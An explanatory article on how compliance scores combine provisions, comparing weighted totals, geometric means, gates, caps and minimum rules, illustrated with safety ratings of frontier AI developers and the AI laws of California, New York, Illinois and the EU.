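# Aggregation rules for scoring compliance with mandatory and voluntary safety provisions

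## What does a compliance score combine?

A compliance score is a number, grade or verdict that sums up how well a company meets a set of provisions. A provision is a single requirement or recommendation, such as reporting serious accidents to a regulator or having independent directors on the board. Investors and regulators use these scores to see how listed companies govern themselves. Research groups have recently begun to score frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, on how they handle the risk of catastrophe.

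An assessor who has judged a company on forty provisions uses an aggregation rule to combine the forty results into one. Under a weighted total, the assessor multiplies each provision's score by a weight and adds up the products. This rule is compensatory, because a high score on one provision can make up for a low score on another. Other rules limit that compensation. A gate sets a minimum on a named provision that the company must meet regardless of its other scores. A cap limits the overall result when the company fails a named provision, and a minimum rule sets the overall result equal to the lowest provision score. The choice of rule matters most when a company commits a critical failure, meaning one so serious that good performance elsewhere does not make its conduct acceptable.

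### From provisions to a grade

Statisticians have a standard procedure for combining many indicators into one score. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* starts with the purpose and users of the index, and warns that defining the concept may take up to two thirds of the total time. The later steps are selecting indicators, treating the data, scaling, weighting and aggregating. A compliance score is built in much the same way, as two ratings of AI developers illustrate.

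A compliance score depends first on which provisions it covers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from benchmark results to whistleblower protection and military contracts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, applies 65 criteria only to safety frameworks, the policies developers publish for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The choice of provisions alone can change how companies rank. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the SaferAI assessment, while the Future of Life Institute placed Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute a similar gap between their results and earlier ratings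 to their focus on explicit written commitments, which were more specific in Meta's framework.

Next the assessor gathers evidence, and some provisions drop out for reasons unrelated to their importance. The Future of Life Institute relied on public documents up to June 3, 2026 and on a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies returned. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) because companies rarely disclose their investments in that protection. It also had to assume that official company reports were truthful. The SaferAI team faced a related problem because frameworks contain promises, which companies may not keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its evaluations), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

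Scoring a provision requires deciding how much credit to give for partial fulfilment. Stelling and colleagues use seven levels: 0% if the framework does not mention the criterion, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for increasing detail, and 100% for exemplary treatment. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Their scale measures whether a commitment exists, so a developer that defines a danger threshold but sets it far too high can still score well on that criterion.

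Scores in different units need a common scale. One widely used method, min-max scaling, subtracts the group's lowest score from each score and divides by the group's range. If companies' results on a safety test run from 40 to 90, a company with 65 gets (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.5, or 50 out of 100. The best company in the group always gets 100, however poor its practice, which makes the method awkward for judging safety. Both AI ratings avoid this problem by grading against absolute standards.

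The next step is to weight the scores. SaferAI gives its four dimensions of risk management equal weight and weights the criteria within each by how important its researchers consider them. The Future of Life Institute leaves weighting to a panel of seven experts. A reviewer reads the evidence on every indicator in a domain and gives each company one letter grade for that domain, with no fixed weights. The reviewer therefore scores single provisions, weights them and does the first round of aggregation mentally, so nobody else can reconstruct these steps.

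The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. The European Commission advises index builders to decide at this step whether a surplus in one indicator may offset a deficit in another, which averaging allows.

The last step converts the score into a grade or verdict. The Institute uses American grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+, which starts at 2.3. OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C, one step lower, though it was closer to the C+ boundary than Anthropic's score was.

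### Kinds of provision

A provision is mandatory if a law, regulation, or binding listing or certification rule requires it, and voluntary if a company may decline it without breaking any such rule. Under "comply or explain", an intermediate arrangement common in corporate governance, a company either follows a recommendation or states publicly why it does not.

*Corporate Governance Codes and Scorecard*, from the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's private-sector arm), describes governance codes as usually part of a country's "soft law", aimed mainly at listed companies. Countries apply them as voluntary, mandatory or comply-or-explain. The same recommendation, for example that a board have an audit committee, can therefore be binding in one country and optional in another. Under comply or explain, the recommendation is voluntary, but where a listing rule backs the code,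 a company must explain any departure from it. A company that departs and gives its reasons therefore obeys the rule without following the recommendation, and an assessor who scores the provision yes or no has to decide whether to count that company as compliant.

Voluntary pledges are promises that no rule requires a company to make. Companies can also adopt practices that no code asks for. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for some of these, including answering its own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

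The same document can contain both mandatory and voluntary provisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is a statute, but it includes actions that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to take, such as reporting serious incidents involving models below the legal size threshold. An assessor who marks every provision of a statute as mandatory will misclassify these voluntary provisions.

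### Legal status and seriousness

How binding a provision is does not determine how much harm results from failing to meet it. For example, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model that lists, among other things, the developer's website and the languages the model supports. A developer that leaves out the languages breaks the law but endangers nobody.

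Under SB 53, by contrast, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days. A developer that discovers that a hostile group has copied its most dangerous model therefore has no incident-reporting duty under the Act until somebody is hurt. The Act also sets no level of protection for weights. A large developer must describe how it approaches the security of unreleased weights and then do what it has described. Similarly, it must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in testing, but on the text of the Act that extent could be nil. SB 53 does not require independent testing, even though a test that catches a dangerous capability before release could prevent a disaster.

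Legislators grade breaches by gravity. In California, the civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a large developer that fails to file an administrative disclosure statement, and up to $1 million for a first failure to report a critical safety incident. An assessor has to record each provision's legal status and the gravity of a breach separately, because a weight based on legal status alone would rank the missing list of languages above the missing outside test.

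### The frontier AI instruments in December 2026

Most of the provisions that assessors can currently use to judge a frontier AI developer come from six instruments. Two of the three American state laws had been enacted but were not yet in force as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Since when | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI | Providers of general-purpose models, with added duties for models that pose systemic risk | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
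| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No one by law; companies choose to sign | July 2025 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers active in New York, with added duties on large ones | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
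| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | May 2024 | None |

Stelling and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers whose models pose systemic risk, and that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires it to supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. A company that declines to sign breaks no rule, but it must show compliance with the Act some other way. The dates and fines in the table follow Articles 101 and 113 of the Act as adopted in 2024. Under that text, providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

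California's law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. All of these developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause sets fines only for the large ones.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to clarify it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers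 have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register there by January 1 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*).

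Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The engrossed bill also delays the duty to publish a safety framework until 2028, so a company without one in 2027 could be violating the law in California and New York but not in Illinois.

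In the Seoul commitments, made at the 2024 AI summit, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not done so, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both companies to publish one. The pledge carries no penalty for failing to publish.

These instruments overlap heavily. All six involve a published or submitted safety framework, and the Illinois bill repeats California's list of ten required topics almost word for word. An assessor who enters each instrument as a separate provision may count one document six times. The legal status of a practice can also change while the practice stays the same. A large developer that published a framework in 2025 went beyond what California law required, but in 2026 the law required it. Before making frameworks compulsory, the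 California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or sufficiently.

The Future of Life Institute counts the EU Code and the Seoul pledge as two of its indicators of voluntary cooperation. It gave reviewers the relevant provisions of the three state laws as background but set no grading threshold for them, so each reviewer would decide how much to lower a company's score for breaking one of those laws.

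### Ranking, diagnosis and permission

How provisions should be combined depends on how the reader will use the result. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a standard manual, covers indicators that compare and rank countries. To rank companies, the assessor needs the same provisions, evidence and scale for each one, and an order that stays the same under reasonable changes in the weights. The level of the scores matters much less. A company can rank first without a high score, as Anthropic did in the SaferAI assessment with 34 points out of 100.

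A company that wants to improve needs its result on each criterion and the reasons for it. Its rank and total score are of little use because aggregation removes that detail. Stelling and colleagues give a score, quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

A regulator deciding whether to permit something needs a threshold and enough evidence to judge whether a company meets it. A false pass lets through a company that does not meet the standard, and a false fail stops one that does. One of these errors can do far more harm than the other, and a ranking does not help weigh them, because the best company in a weak field may still fall below the threshold. The regulator also has to decide in advance which failures a company cannot offset with strengths elsewhere.

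None of the three state laws makes the release of a model depend on a score. The closest thing to a permit is a clause in the engrossed Illinois General Assembly bill. From 2027, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid the fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons. Under that clause, permission to operate does not depend on how strong a developer's safeguards are.

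## How does a weighted total work, and when can it hide a critical failure?

An assessor can judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough by scoring each provision from 0 to 1, combining the scores in a weighted total and comparing the total with a pass mark. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, report that most composite indices use such totals. Because strong scores make up for weak ones, a developer can sometimes fail a provision completely and still pass. Whether this can happen on a critical provision depends on the weights and the pass mark, so the assessor can check before scoring anyone.

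### Weights as exchange rates

Let x_i be a company's score on provision i and w_i the weight of that provision, with weights that add up to 1. The weighted arithmetic mean is:

T = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

A company that loses one point (a hundredth of the scale) on provision i loses w_i points from its total, and it can make up the loss by gaining w_i/w_j points on another provision, j. If incident reporting has a weight of 0.30 and whistleblower protection a weight of 0.10, three extra points for whistleblower protection offset each point lost on incident reporting. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that in a weighted sum this ratio is the same at every level of performance. Each point lost on incident reporting therefore takes the same three points to offset, whether the company let an excellent reporting system slip a little or abandoned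 what was left of a poor one.

Index builders usually choose weights by asking how important each item is. Munda and Nardo object that weights in a weighted total are exchange rates, which set how much of one item makes up for a loss on another, and that this is different from importance. An assessor may believe that securing a model matters more than protecting whistleblowers, and also that no amount of whistleblower protection excuses leaving the model unsecured. Positive weights cannot express the second belief, because they always imply that some finite amount of whistleblower protection would make up for the unsecured model. The confusion is common enough that Kovacic lists both meanings of a weight in *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

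In a weighted sum, the weights determine how many points on one provision make up for a loss on another. According to Munda and Nardo, only one method produces weights with this meaning. The assessor imagines two companies that differ on only two provisions and adjusts one score until the companies seem equally good. If a company with 100 for security and 40 for whistleblower protection seems as good as one with 80 and 100, then 20 points of security are worth 60 of whistleblower protection, and security must have three times the weight. Because the weights add up to 1, the assessor needs n − 1 such judgements to set the weights for n provisions, or 64 for a list of 65 criteria. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than rating importance and that it does not work when the scores are uncertain.

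### The geometric mean

An assessor who wants low scores to cost more can multiply instead of adding. The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and takes the product:

G = x_1^(w_1) × x_2^(w_2) × … × x_n^(w_n)

With equal weights, the weighted product is the nth root of the product of the n scores. The trade-off between provisions now depends on the company's current scores. For small changes, each point lost on provision i takes a gain of (w_i/w_j) × (x_j/x_i) points on provision j to offset. With equal weights and scores of 0.2 on i and 0.8 on j, that is about four points on j for each point lost on i. The required gain rises without limit as x_i approaches zero, and at zero the whole product is zero whatever the other scores are.

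The arithmetic and geometric means are both cases of a general formula, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) give in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* as (w_1 x_1^p + … + w_n x_n^p)^(1/p), where the weights again add up to 1. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Lower values of p make low scores count for more.

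The geometric mean still lets companies make up for low scores with high ones. With equal weights, a company that halves one score and doubles another keeps the same result. The United Nations adopted the geometric mean in 2010 for the Human Development Index, which combines countries' health, education and income, because it makes such compensation harder than an arithmetic mean does. According to OECD guidance, a country also gains more from improving its weakest areas under a geometric mean than under an arithmetic one.

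A fictitious data set in the review by da Silva Vieira and colleagues shows how the choice of mean can change a ranking. Country C scores 0 on carbon emissions and material use, but 0.74, 0.70 and 0.93 on life expectancy, education and income. Country J's scores are all mediocre, ranging from 0.19 to 0.66. The arithmetic mean is 0.47 for C and 0.44 for J, so C ranks eighth of ten and J ninth, but they swap places under the geometric mean.

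The same data show a drawback of the geometric mean. Country I, with perfect environmental scores and zeros on everything else, ties with Country C because both products are zero. If a company has a zero on one provision, its geometric mean is zero regardless of its other scores, so improving those scores does not raise its total. Min-max scaling makes this worse because it gives the lowest-scoring company on each provision a zero, and therefore a total of zero, even if that company's practice is acceptable.

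### Two developers and a pass mark

Suppose an assessor scores two AI developers on five equally weighted provisions, with a pass mark of 0.75. Developer A fully meets four provisions but does nothing on the fifth, which requires it to secure its model weights. Developer B does a fair job on all five.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | 0 | 0.7 |
| Each of the other four provisions | 1 | 0.7 |
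| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 (pass) | 0.70 (fail) |
| Geometric mean | 0 (fail) | 0.70 (fail) |

Under the arithmetic mean, developer A passes with unsecured model weights, while developer B fails with reasonable protection. Someone who steals A's model can run it without A's safeguards, and A's good record on testing and reporting does nothing to prevent that. If leaving the weights unsecured is a critical failure, A's result is a false pass, which the geometric mean corrects by failing A. B still fails, because its scores are all the same and average 0.70 under either formula. Whether that is a false fail depends on whether the pass mark should accept 0.7 on every provision.

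Changing the weights has a limited effect. B's total is 0.70 under any weights. If security has weight w, A's total is 1 − w, so A fails once w exceeds 0.25 but still ranks above B until w reaches 0.30.

The geometric mean is less strict than the table suggests, because it depends heavily on how the assessor scores a very poor performance. The SaferAI scale described earlier gives 10% for a bare acknowledgement of a topic. If A publishes a sentence admitting that model theft is a risk, its security score rises to 0.1 and its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.63. At 0.25, the next level of the scale, the mean reaches 0.76 and A passes. The lowest passing security score is about 0.24 (0.75 to the fifth power), so the assessor's choice between the two lowest levels above zero can decide the verdict.

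A reader who sees only the 0.80 cannot tell A from a third developer that scores 0.8 on all five provisions. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021), in *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, suggest publishing an interval whose upper end lets high scores fully offset low ones and whose lower end reflects the worst performance. They calculate both ends from distances to the best and worst values in the group, but a simplified version could run from the lowest score to the average. A's interval would then run from 0 to 0.80, while B's would be the single value 0.70. A's wide interval shows that the separate scores need checking, but it does not settle whether A should pass.

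### When a zero blocks a pass

The example generalises. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1 and the pass mark is t. A company that scores 0 on provision i and 1 on everything else gets a total of 1 − w_i, the highest total available to any company with that zero. The zero rules out a pass only if this best total is below the pass mark:

1 − w_i < t, or equivalently w_i > 1 − t

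At a pass mark of 0.75, failing one provision is enough to prevent a pass only if that provision's weight is above 0.25. Because the weights sum to 1, at most three provisions can have weights that high. An assessor who gives three provisions 0.26 each has only 0.22 left for all the others. The maximum rises with the pass mark, from one provision at 0.50 to nine at 0.90.

Long lists of provisions make the condition very hard to meet. With 65 equally weighted provisions, each has a weight of 1/65, or about 1.5%. A single zero can block a pass by itself only if the pass mark exceeds 64/65, or about 98.5%. At a pass mark of 0.75, a company could score zero on any 16 provisions, even the 16 most important, and still pass with full marks on the other 49.

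Few companies get full marks on everything else, so an assessor should also calculate the average a company needs on the remaining provisions to make up for a zero, which is t/(1 − w_i). Developer A needs 0.94 on its other four provisions, which is demanding. With 65 equal weights, a company needs only 0.762, little more than the 0.75 it would have needed anyway. An assessor who adds provisions to be thorough, and spreads the weight evenly, therefore makes each failure easier to offset.

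A large weight protects less well against a very poor score than against a zero. A score of s on provision i blocks a pass only if w_i × (1 − s) exceeds 1 − t, where w_i is the provision's weight and t is the pass mark. If security has a weight of 0.30 and the pass mark is 0.75, any security score below about 0.17 blocks a pass, but a company that scores 0.2 on security can still pass.

Many ratings group provisions into dimensions, so a provision's weight in the total is its share of the dimension multiplied by the dimension's weight. SaferAI, for instance, gives each of its four dimensions a quarter of the total. No criterion can therefore have a weight above 0.25. If the pass mark were 75%, a company could score zero on any one criterion, or even on an entire dimension, and still pass with full marks on everything else.

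According to OECD guidance, when two indicators overlap by measuring the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights. If one lapse produces zeros on several provisions, the assessor should therefore compare their combined weight with 1 − t. Overlap can also help a company hide a failure. Suppose a published safety framework satisfies six of ten equally weighted provisions. The company gets 0.6 of its total from that one document and loses only 0.1 if it leaves its model unprotected.

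Under a geometric mean, a zero blocks a pass whatever its weight, but a score just above zero may not. If all other scores are perfect, the company fails only when its score on provision i is below t^(1/w_i). With five equal weights and a pass mark of 0.75, that threshold is 0.24, as in the example above. With 65 equal weights, it falls below one hundred-millionth. A company with 0.01 on one provision and 1 on the other 64 has a geometric mean of 0.93. On a long list, then, a critical failure blocks a pass only if the assessor is willing to score it zero. The assessor has to add a gate or a cap to make a provision with a small weight decisive in every case.

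### Stated weight and actual influence

A provision's weight determines how many points it contributes to a company's total. It does not determine how much the provision affects differences between companies. Paruolo and colleagues measure that influence with the correlation ratio, a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

S_i = variance of the average total at each value of x_i ÷ variance of the total

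Variance measures how widely values are spread. The ratio is the share by which the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if the score on provision i were fixed. A value near 1 means this score almost determines the order, and a value near 0 means it hardly matters.

Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six indices, including the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. That ranking covered opinions of academics and recruiters, citations, international staff and students, and the ratio of teachers to students, which was its key measure of teaching. The teacher-student ratio had a stated weight of 0.20, but its share was 0.09 when they rescaled the influences to add up to 1. The same calculation on their figures gives recruiters' opinions a share of about 0.24, although the stated weight was 0.10. Prospective students who read the published weights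 would have thought that teaching counted twice as much as recruiters' opinions, when it had well under half their influence on the results.

Unequal spread is one cause of such gaps. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1 and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total and the other two for 11% each. Correlation is another cause. Suppose the dean rescales all three to the same variance, but staff who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration (a correlation of 0.7). Teaching and administration then each rise to an influence of 0.66, while publications have an influence of 0.23. Strong correlation among all the components can also cancel out differences in weight. In the 2009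 Human Development Index, the stated weights ranged from 0.11 to 0.33, yet the four indicators had nearly equal influence.

Changing the weights often cannot give each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do so for five of the indices. In four of the five cases, some weights were negative, which would penalise good performance on those components. They suggest that index builders publish each component's actual influence or consider a rule that lets high scores offset low ones less.

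A provision's effect on the ranking depends on how much companies differ on it. If every developer publishes a safety framework because the law requires it, publication doesn't affect the ranking. If every developer protects its model weights poorly, security doesn't affect the ranking either, and the company in first place may be as exposed as the one in last. A provision that everyone satisfies still affects who passes, because a weight of 0.20 brings every company 0.20 closer to the pass mark. Whether a zero on a provision can block a pass therefore depends on its stated weight.

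An assessor of AI developers will struggle to estimate these influences reliably because there are few companies to compare. The university ranking covered about 400 institutions, whereas SaferAI assessed 12 companies on 65 criteria. OECD guidance advises against statistical analysis of the relationships among indicators when the sample is small relative to the number of indicators. With a dozen companies, listing the range of scores on each provision is more informative.

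### The case for totals

Weighted totals remain popular for good reasons. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero list their theoretical weaknesses but also call them intuitive and easy to use. The OECD, presenting its own composite indices, argues that interpreting one number is easier than looking for a common trend across many separate indicators, though it admits that readers often misunderstand such numbers.

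An arithmetic total also uses all the information in the scores, because any change in a score with a weight above zero changes the total. Munda and Nardo favour rules that limit compensation when weights stand for importance, but acknowledge that those rules may discard information about the size of differences. For example, a rule that records only which of two companies does better on each provision treats a narrow lead the same as a wide one.

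This sensitivity rewards partial progress. If a company raises its whistleblower protection from 0.2 to 0.4, its total rises by a fifth of that provision's weight, even if the company is still far from full compliance and has more serious problems elsewhere. A company that cannot fix its worst problem this year still has a reason to fix others. But it also has a reason to start with the easiest points. If writing a policy document and securing a data centre have the same weight, a company that wants a higher total will write the document first.

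Totals can reduce the effect of scoring errors, which arise when reviewers misread documents or disagree about partial fulfilment. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error on one provision doesn't help predict errors on the others, they partly cancel out. With n equally weighted provisions and a typical error (standard deviation) of e on each, the typical error of the total is e/√n. If e is 0.2, a total of 5 provisions has a typical error of 0.09 and a total of 65 has one of 0.025, while a verdict that depends on a single provision has one of 0.2. Developer A's margin of 0.05 above the pass mark is about half the typical error with 5 provisions, and would be twice the typical error with 65. OECD guidance derives a similar result for a more general model, in which the composite becomes more precise as the number of indicators rises, as long as their errors are independent.

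The errors in a compliance score are often not independent. One reviewer may be lenient throughout, or a company may exaggerate in all its documents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of a total of 65 provisions is 0.14 instead of 0.025, and adding more provisions hardly reduces it. Averaging also makes only the estimate of the average more precise, so an assessor with a very precise total is still just as unsure whether the company has secured its model. The statistical argument for a total is therefore strong when comparing companies' general quality but weak when detecting a particular critical failure.

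### What a total assumes about scales and independence

Anyone who adds up scores assumes that equal differences in score stand for equal differences in performance, but many compliance scores only put levels in order. Munda and Nardo complain that index builders sometimes attach arbitrary numbers to ordered categories, and the choice can decide who comes first. Suppose two provisions have equal weight, and "none" is worth 0 and "full" is worth 1. A company with "full" on one provision and "none" on the other gets 0.5. A second company has "partial" on both. If "partial" is worth 0.4, the first company leads, and if it is worth 0.6, the second does.

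The effect of a weight also depends on the range of the scores, and Munda and Nardo show that rescaling does not remove this problem. In the earlier example of min-max scaling, results on a safety test ran from 40 to 90, so one raw point was worth 1/50 of the scale. If a new company joins the group with a result of 10, the range widens to 80 and one raw point is worth only 1/80. A point on the test then offsets less on the other measures, even though the weight is the same. Scaling against fixed standards keeps this trade-off constant when the group changes.

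A weighted sum also assumes what decision theorists call preferential independence, which means that the rate at which an assessor would trade one provision against another doesn't depend on how the company does on the rest. This condition concerns the assessor's values, not whether scores or errors are correlated. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero write that it is very difficult to satisfy in practice, and safety provisions often violate it. For example, safeguards that stop users from misusing a model are very valuable while the developer controls the model, but much less so once a thief can run a copy without them. Whistleblower protection keeps more of its value after a theft, because employees can still report the poor security. The number of points of whistleblower protection needed to make up for a lost point on safeguards therefore depends on a third provision, security.

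Assessors can build such dependence into the formula. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019) uses the Choquet integral, which generalises the weighted sum by allowing weights on pairs of criteria as well as on single ones. In the version used there, each pair contributes its weight multiplied by the lower of its two scores. Suppose an assessor believes that the other four provisions lose most of their value when the model is unsecured. The assessor gives each of the four a weight of 0.05 on its own and 0.20 when paired with security, so the weights add up to 1. Developer A earns 0.05 on each of the four provisions and nothing from the pairs, for a total of 0.20. Developer B earns 0.7 times every weight, so its total stays at 0.70.

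The false pass disappears without any special rule for security, and B now ranks well above A. But with 65 criteria, this version of the Choquet integral can need 2,145 weights, one for each criterion and one for each pair, whereas a weighted sum needs only 65. Corrente and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask a decision-maker for so many numbers directly, so they infer them from simpler comparisons, such as which of two criteria matters more.

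## How do gates, caps and minimum rules work?

An assessor who thinks nothing makes up for an unsecured model can build that judgement directly into the aggregation rule instead of searching for weights that produce it. Several rules do this, and they differ in how many provisions they protect and in what happens to a company that falls short. Developers A and B are again the test case. A scores 0 for securing its model and 1 on the other four provisions, B scores 0.7 on all five, and the pass mark is 0.75.

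### A minimum on every provision

The minimum rule sets the result equal to the lowest score:

M = min(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

Under the minimum rule, A gets 0 and B gets 0.70, so both fail. The minimum is the limit of the power mean as its exponent p goes to minus infinity, so it is the strictest mean in that family. Weights have no effect on it. If a provision required developers to list the languages their model supports, a developer that forgot the list would get 0, the same score as one that left its model unsecured.

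An assessor can avoid this by setting a separate threshold g_i for each provision. A company passes if x_i ≥ g_i for every i. The thresholds can differ, for example 0.9 for security and 0.3 for the list of languages. If they all equal the pass mark, the verdicts are the same as under the minimum rule. With a threshold of 0.6 for every provision, A fails and B passes.

Ratings that group provisions into dimensions can apply the minimum to individual provisions or to dimension averages, but a minimum rule protects against a critical failure only if the assessor applies it before averaging. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero set the lower end of their overall interval at the lowest dimension result, and each dimension result already averages several indicators. Suppose a security dimension has four equally weighted provisions, and a developer scores 0 for securing its model and 1 on the other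 three. Its average for that dimension is 0.75. If its other dimensions score at least as high, the minimum across dimensions is also 0.75, and the developer passes despite scoring 0 for securing its model.

### Gates and caps

Most assessors don't think every provision deserves this protection. They can put gates on a few provisions and use a weighted total T for general performance. A company then passes if

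x_i ≥ g_i for every gated provision i, and T ≥ t

where t is the pass mark. A cap instead limits the result R of a company that fails a named provision:

R = min(T, c) if x_i < g_i, and R = T otherwise

Here c is the highest result such a company can get.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0 (fail) | 0.70 (fail) |
| Threshold of 0.6 on every provision | Fail | Pass |
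| Gate of 0.5 on security, then the total | Fails the gate | Passes the gate, but fails with a total of 0.70 |
| Cap of 0.6 if security is below 0.5 | 0.60 (fail) | 0.70 (fail) |

B passes the gate comfortably but misses the pass mark by 0.05. A gate tests only whether a company's security is good enough, so an assessor who uses one still has to choose a pass mark for everything else. An assessor who considers B acceptable should lower the pass mark to 0.70. The gate will still stop A, even though its total of 0.80 is above the new mark.

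A cap below the pass mark fails every company it applies to, just as a gate would. A cap of 0.78 would lower A's score but still let A pass, and a cap of 0.80 or more would not affect A. An assessor can set caps at different levels to reflect how serious different failures are, but every cap on a critical failure has to be below the pass mark.

A cap also leaves failing companies with scores, so they can still be ranked, though only roughly. Two developers with unsecured models and totals of 0.80 and 0.65 are both capped at 0.60.

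### Graduated caps

A single failure can be disastrous for one part of a system but less serious for the whole. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (Bottarelli, Epiphaniou and colleagues, 2025) handles this with two caps for each mandatory requirement. Its framework for systems that verify who people are online has more than 400 metrics, grouped into more than 65 mechanisms such as access control. The mechanisms belong to six pillars: security, privacy, ethics, resilience, robustness and reliability. Assessors score every metric from 0 to 100%. A mechanism's score is the weighted total of its metrics, and a pillar's score is the weighted total of its mechanisms. The researchers do not combine the pillar scores, because they regard the pillars as entirely different perspectives on the system.

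Because weights alone did not rule out a good score after a critical failure, they allow designers to mark a metric as mandatory and give it one cap for its mechanism and another for its pillar. Automated password recovery, for example, has caps of 40% and 80%. If a system lacks it, the mechanism cannot score above 40% and the resilience pillar cannot score above 80%. When a system fails several mandatory metrics, the lowest cap at each level applies:

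capped mechanism score = min(mechanism score, lowest mechanism cap among its failed metrics)

capped pillar score = min(pillar score, lowest pillar cap among its failed metrics)

Suppose the mechanism has five equally weighted metrics and the system does perfectly on all except password recovery, which is missing. The cap lowers the mechanism's score from 80% to 40%. As the formulas are written, however, the pillar score is calculated from uncapped mechanism scores, so this mechanism still contributes 80%. If the pillar contains three other equally weighted mechanisms, each with 100%, the pillar cap lowers its score from 95% to 80%. If the other three score only 60%, the pillar scores 65%, which is already under the cap, so the missing password recovery lowers the score no more than an ordinary metric would. The pillar cap therefore affects only systems that would otherwise score above 80%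 on the pillar.

A second failure lowers the cap only if its own cap is lower. Because of the caps, the designers also had to let assessors exclude whole mechanisms. Otherwise, a system that will never include a certain function would have its score capped for lacking it. This is reasonable, but a lenient assessor could exclude a mechanism that the system ought to have. Anyone who publishes capped scores should also list the exclusions.

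Bottarelli and colleagues tried the framework on one identity system, which scored low because they had deliberately kept it simple. This trial cannot show how often caps would change the results of stronger systems. Their tool colours a failed mandatory metric deep pink, along with the mechanism and pillar above it, so a reader can easily trace a capped score to the failure that caused it.

### Cumulative levels

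Some schemes sort requirements into levels, with each level including all the requirements of the levels below it. A company's result is the highest level at which it meets every requirement. The assessor starts at level 1 and stops at the first level with an unmet requirement.

Suppose level 1 requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, level 2 requires them to secure the model and protect whistleblowers, and level 3 requires them to have outsiders test the model. Developer A stays at level 1 because it doesn't meet the security requirement for level 2, although it fully meets the requirement for level 3. Developer B reaches level 3 if a score of 0.6 is enough to meet a requirement, but doesn't even reach level 1 if the threshold is 0.75.

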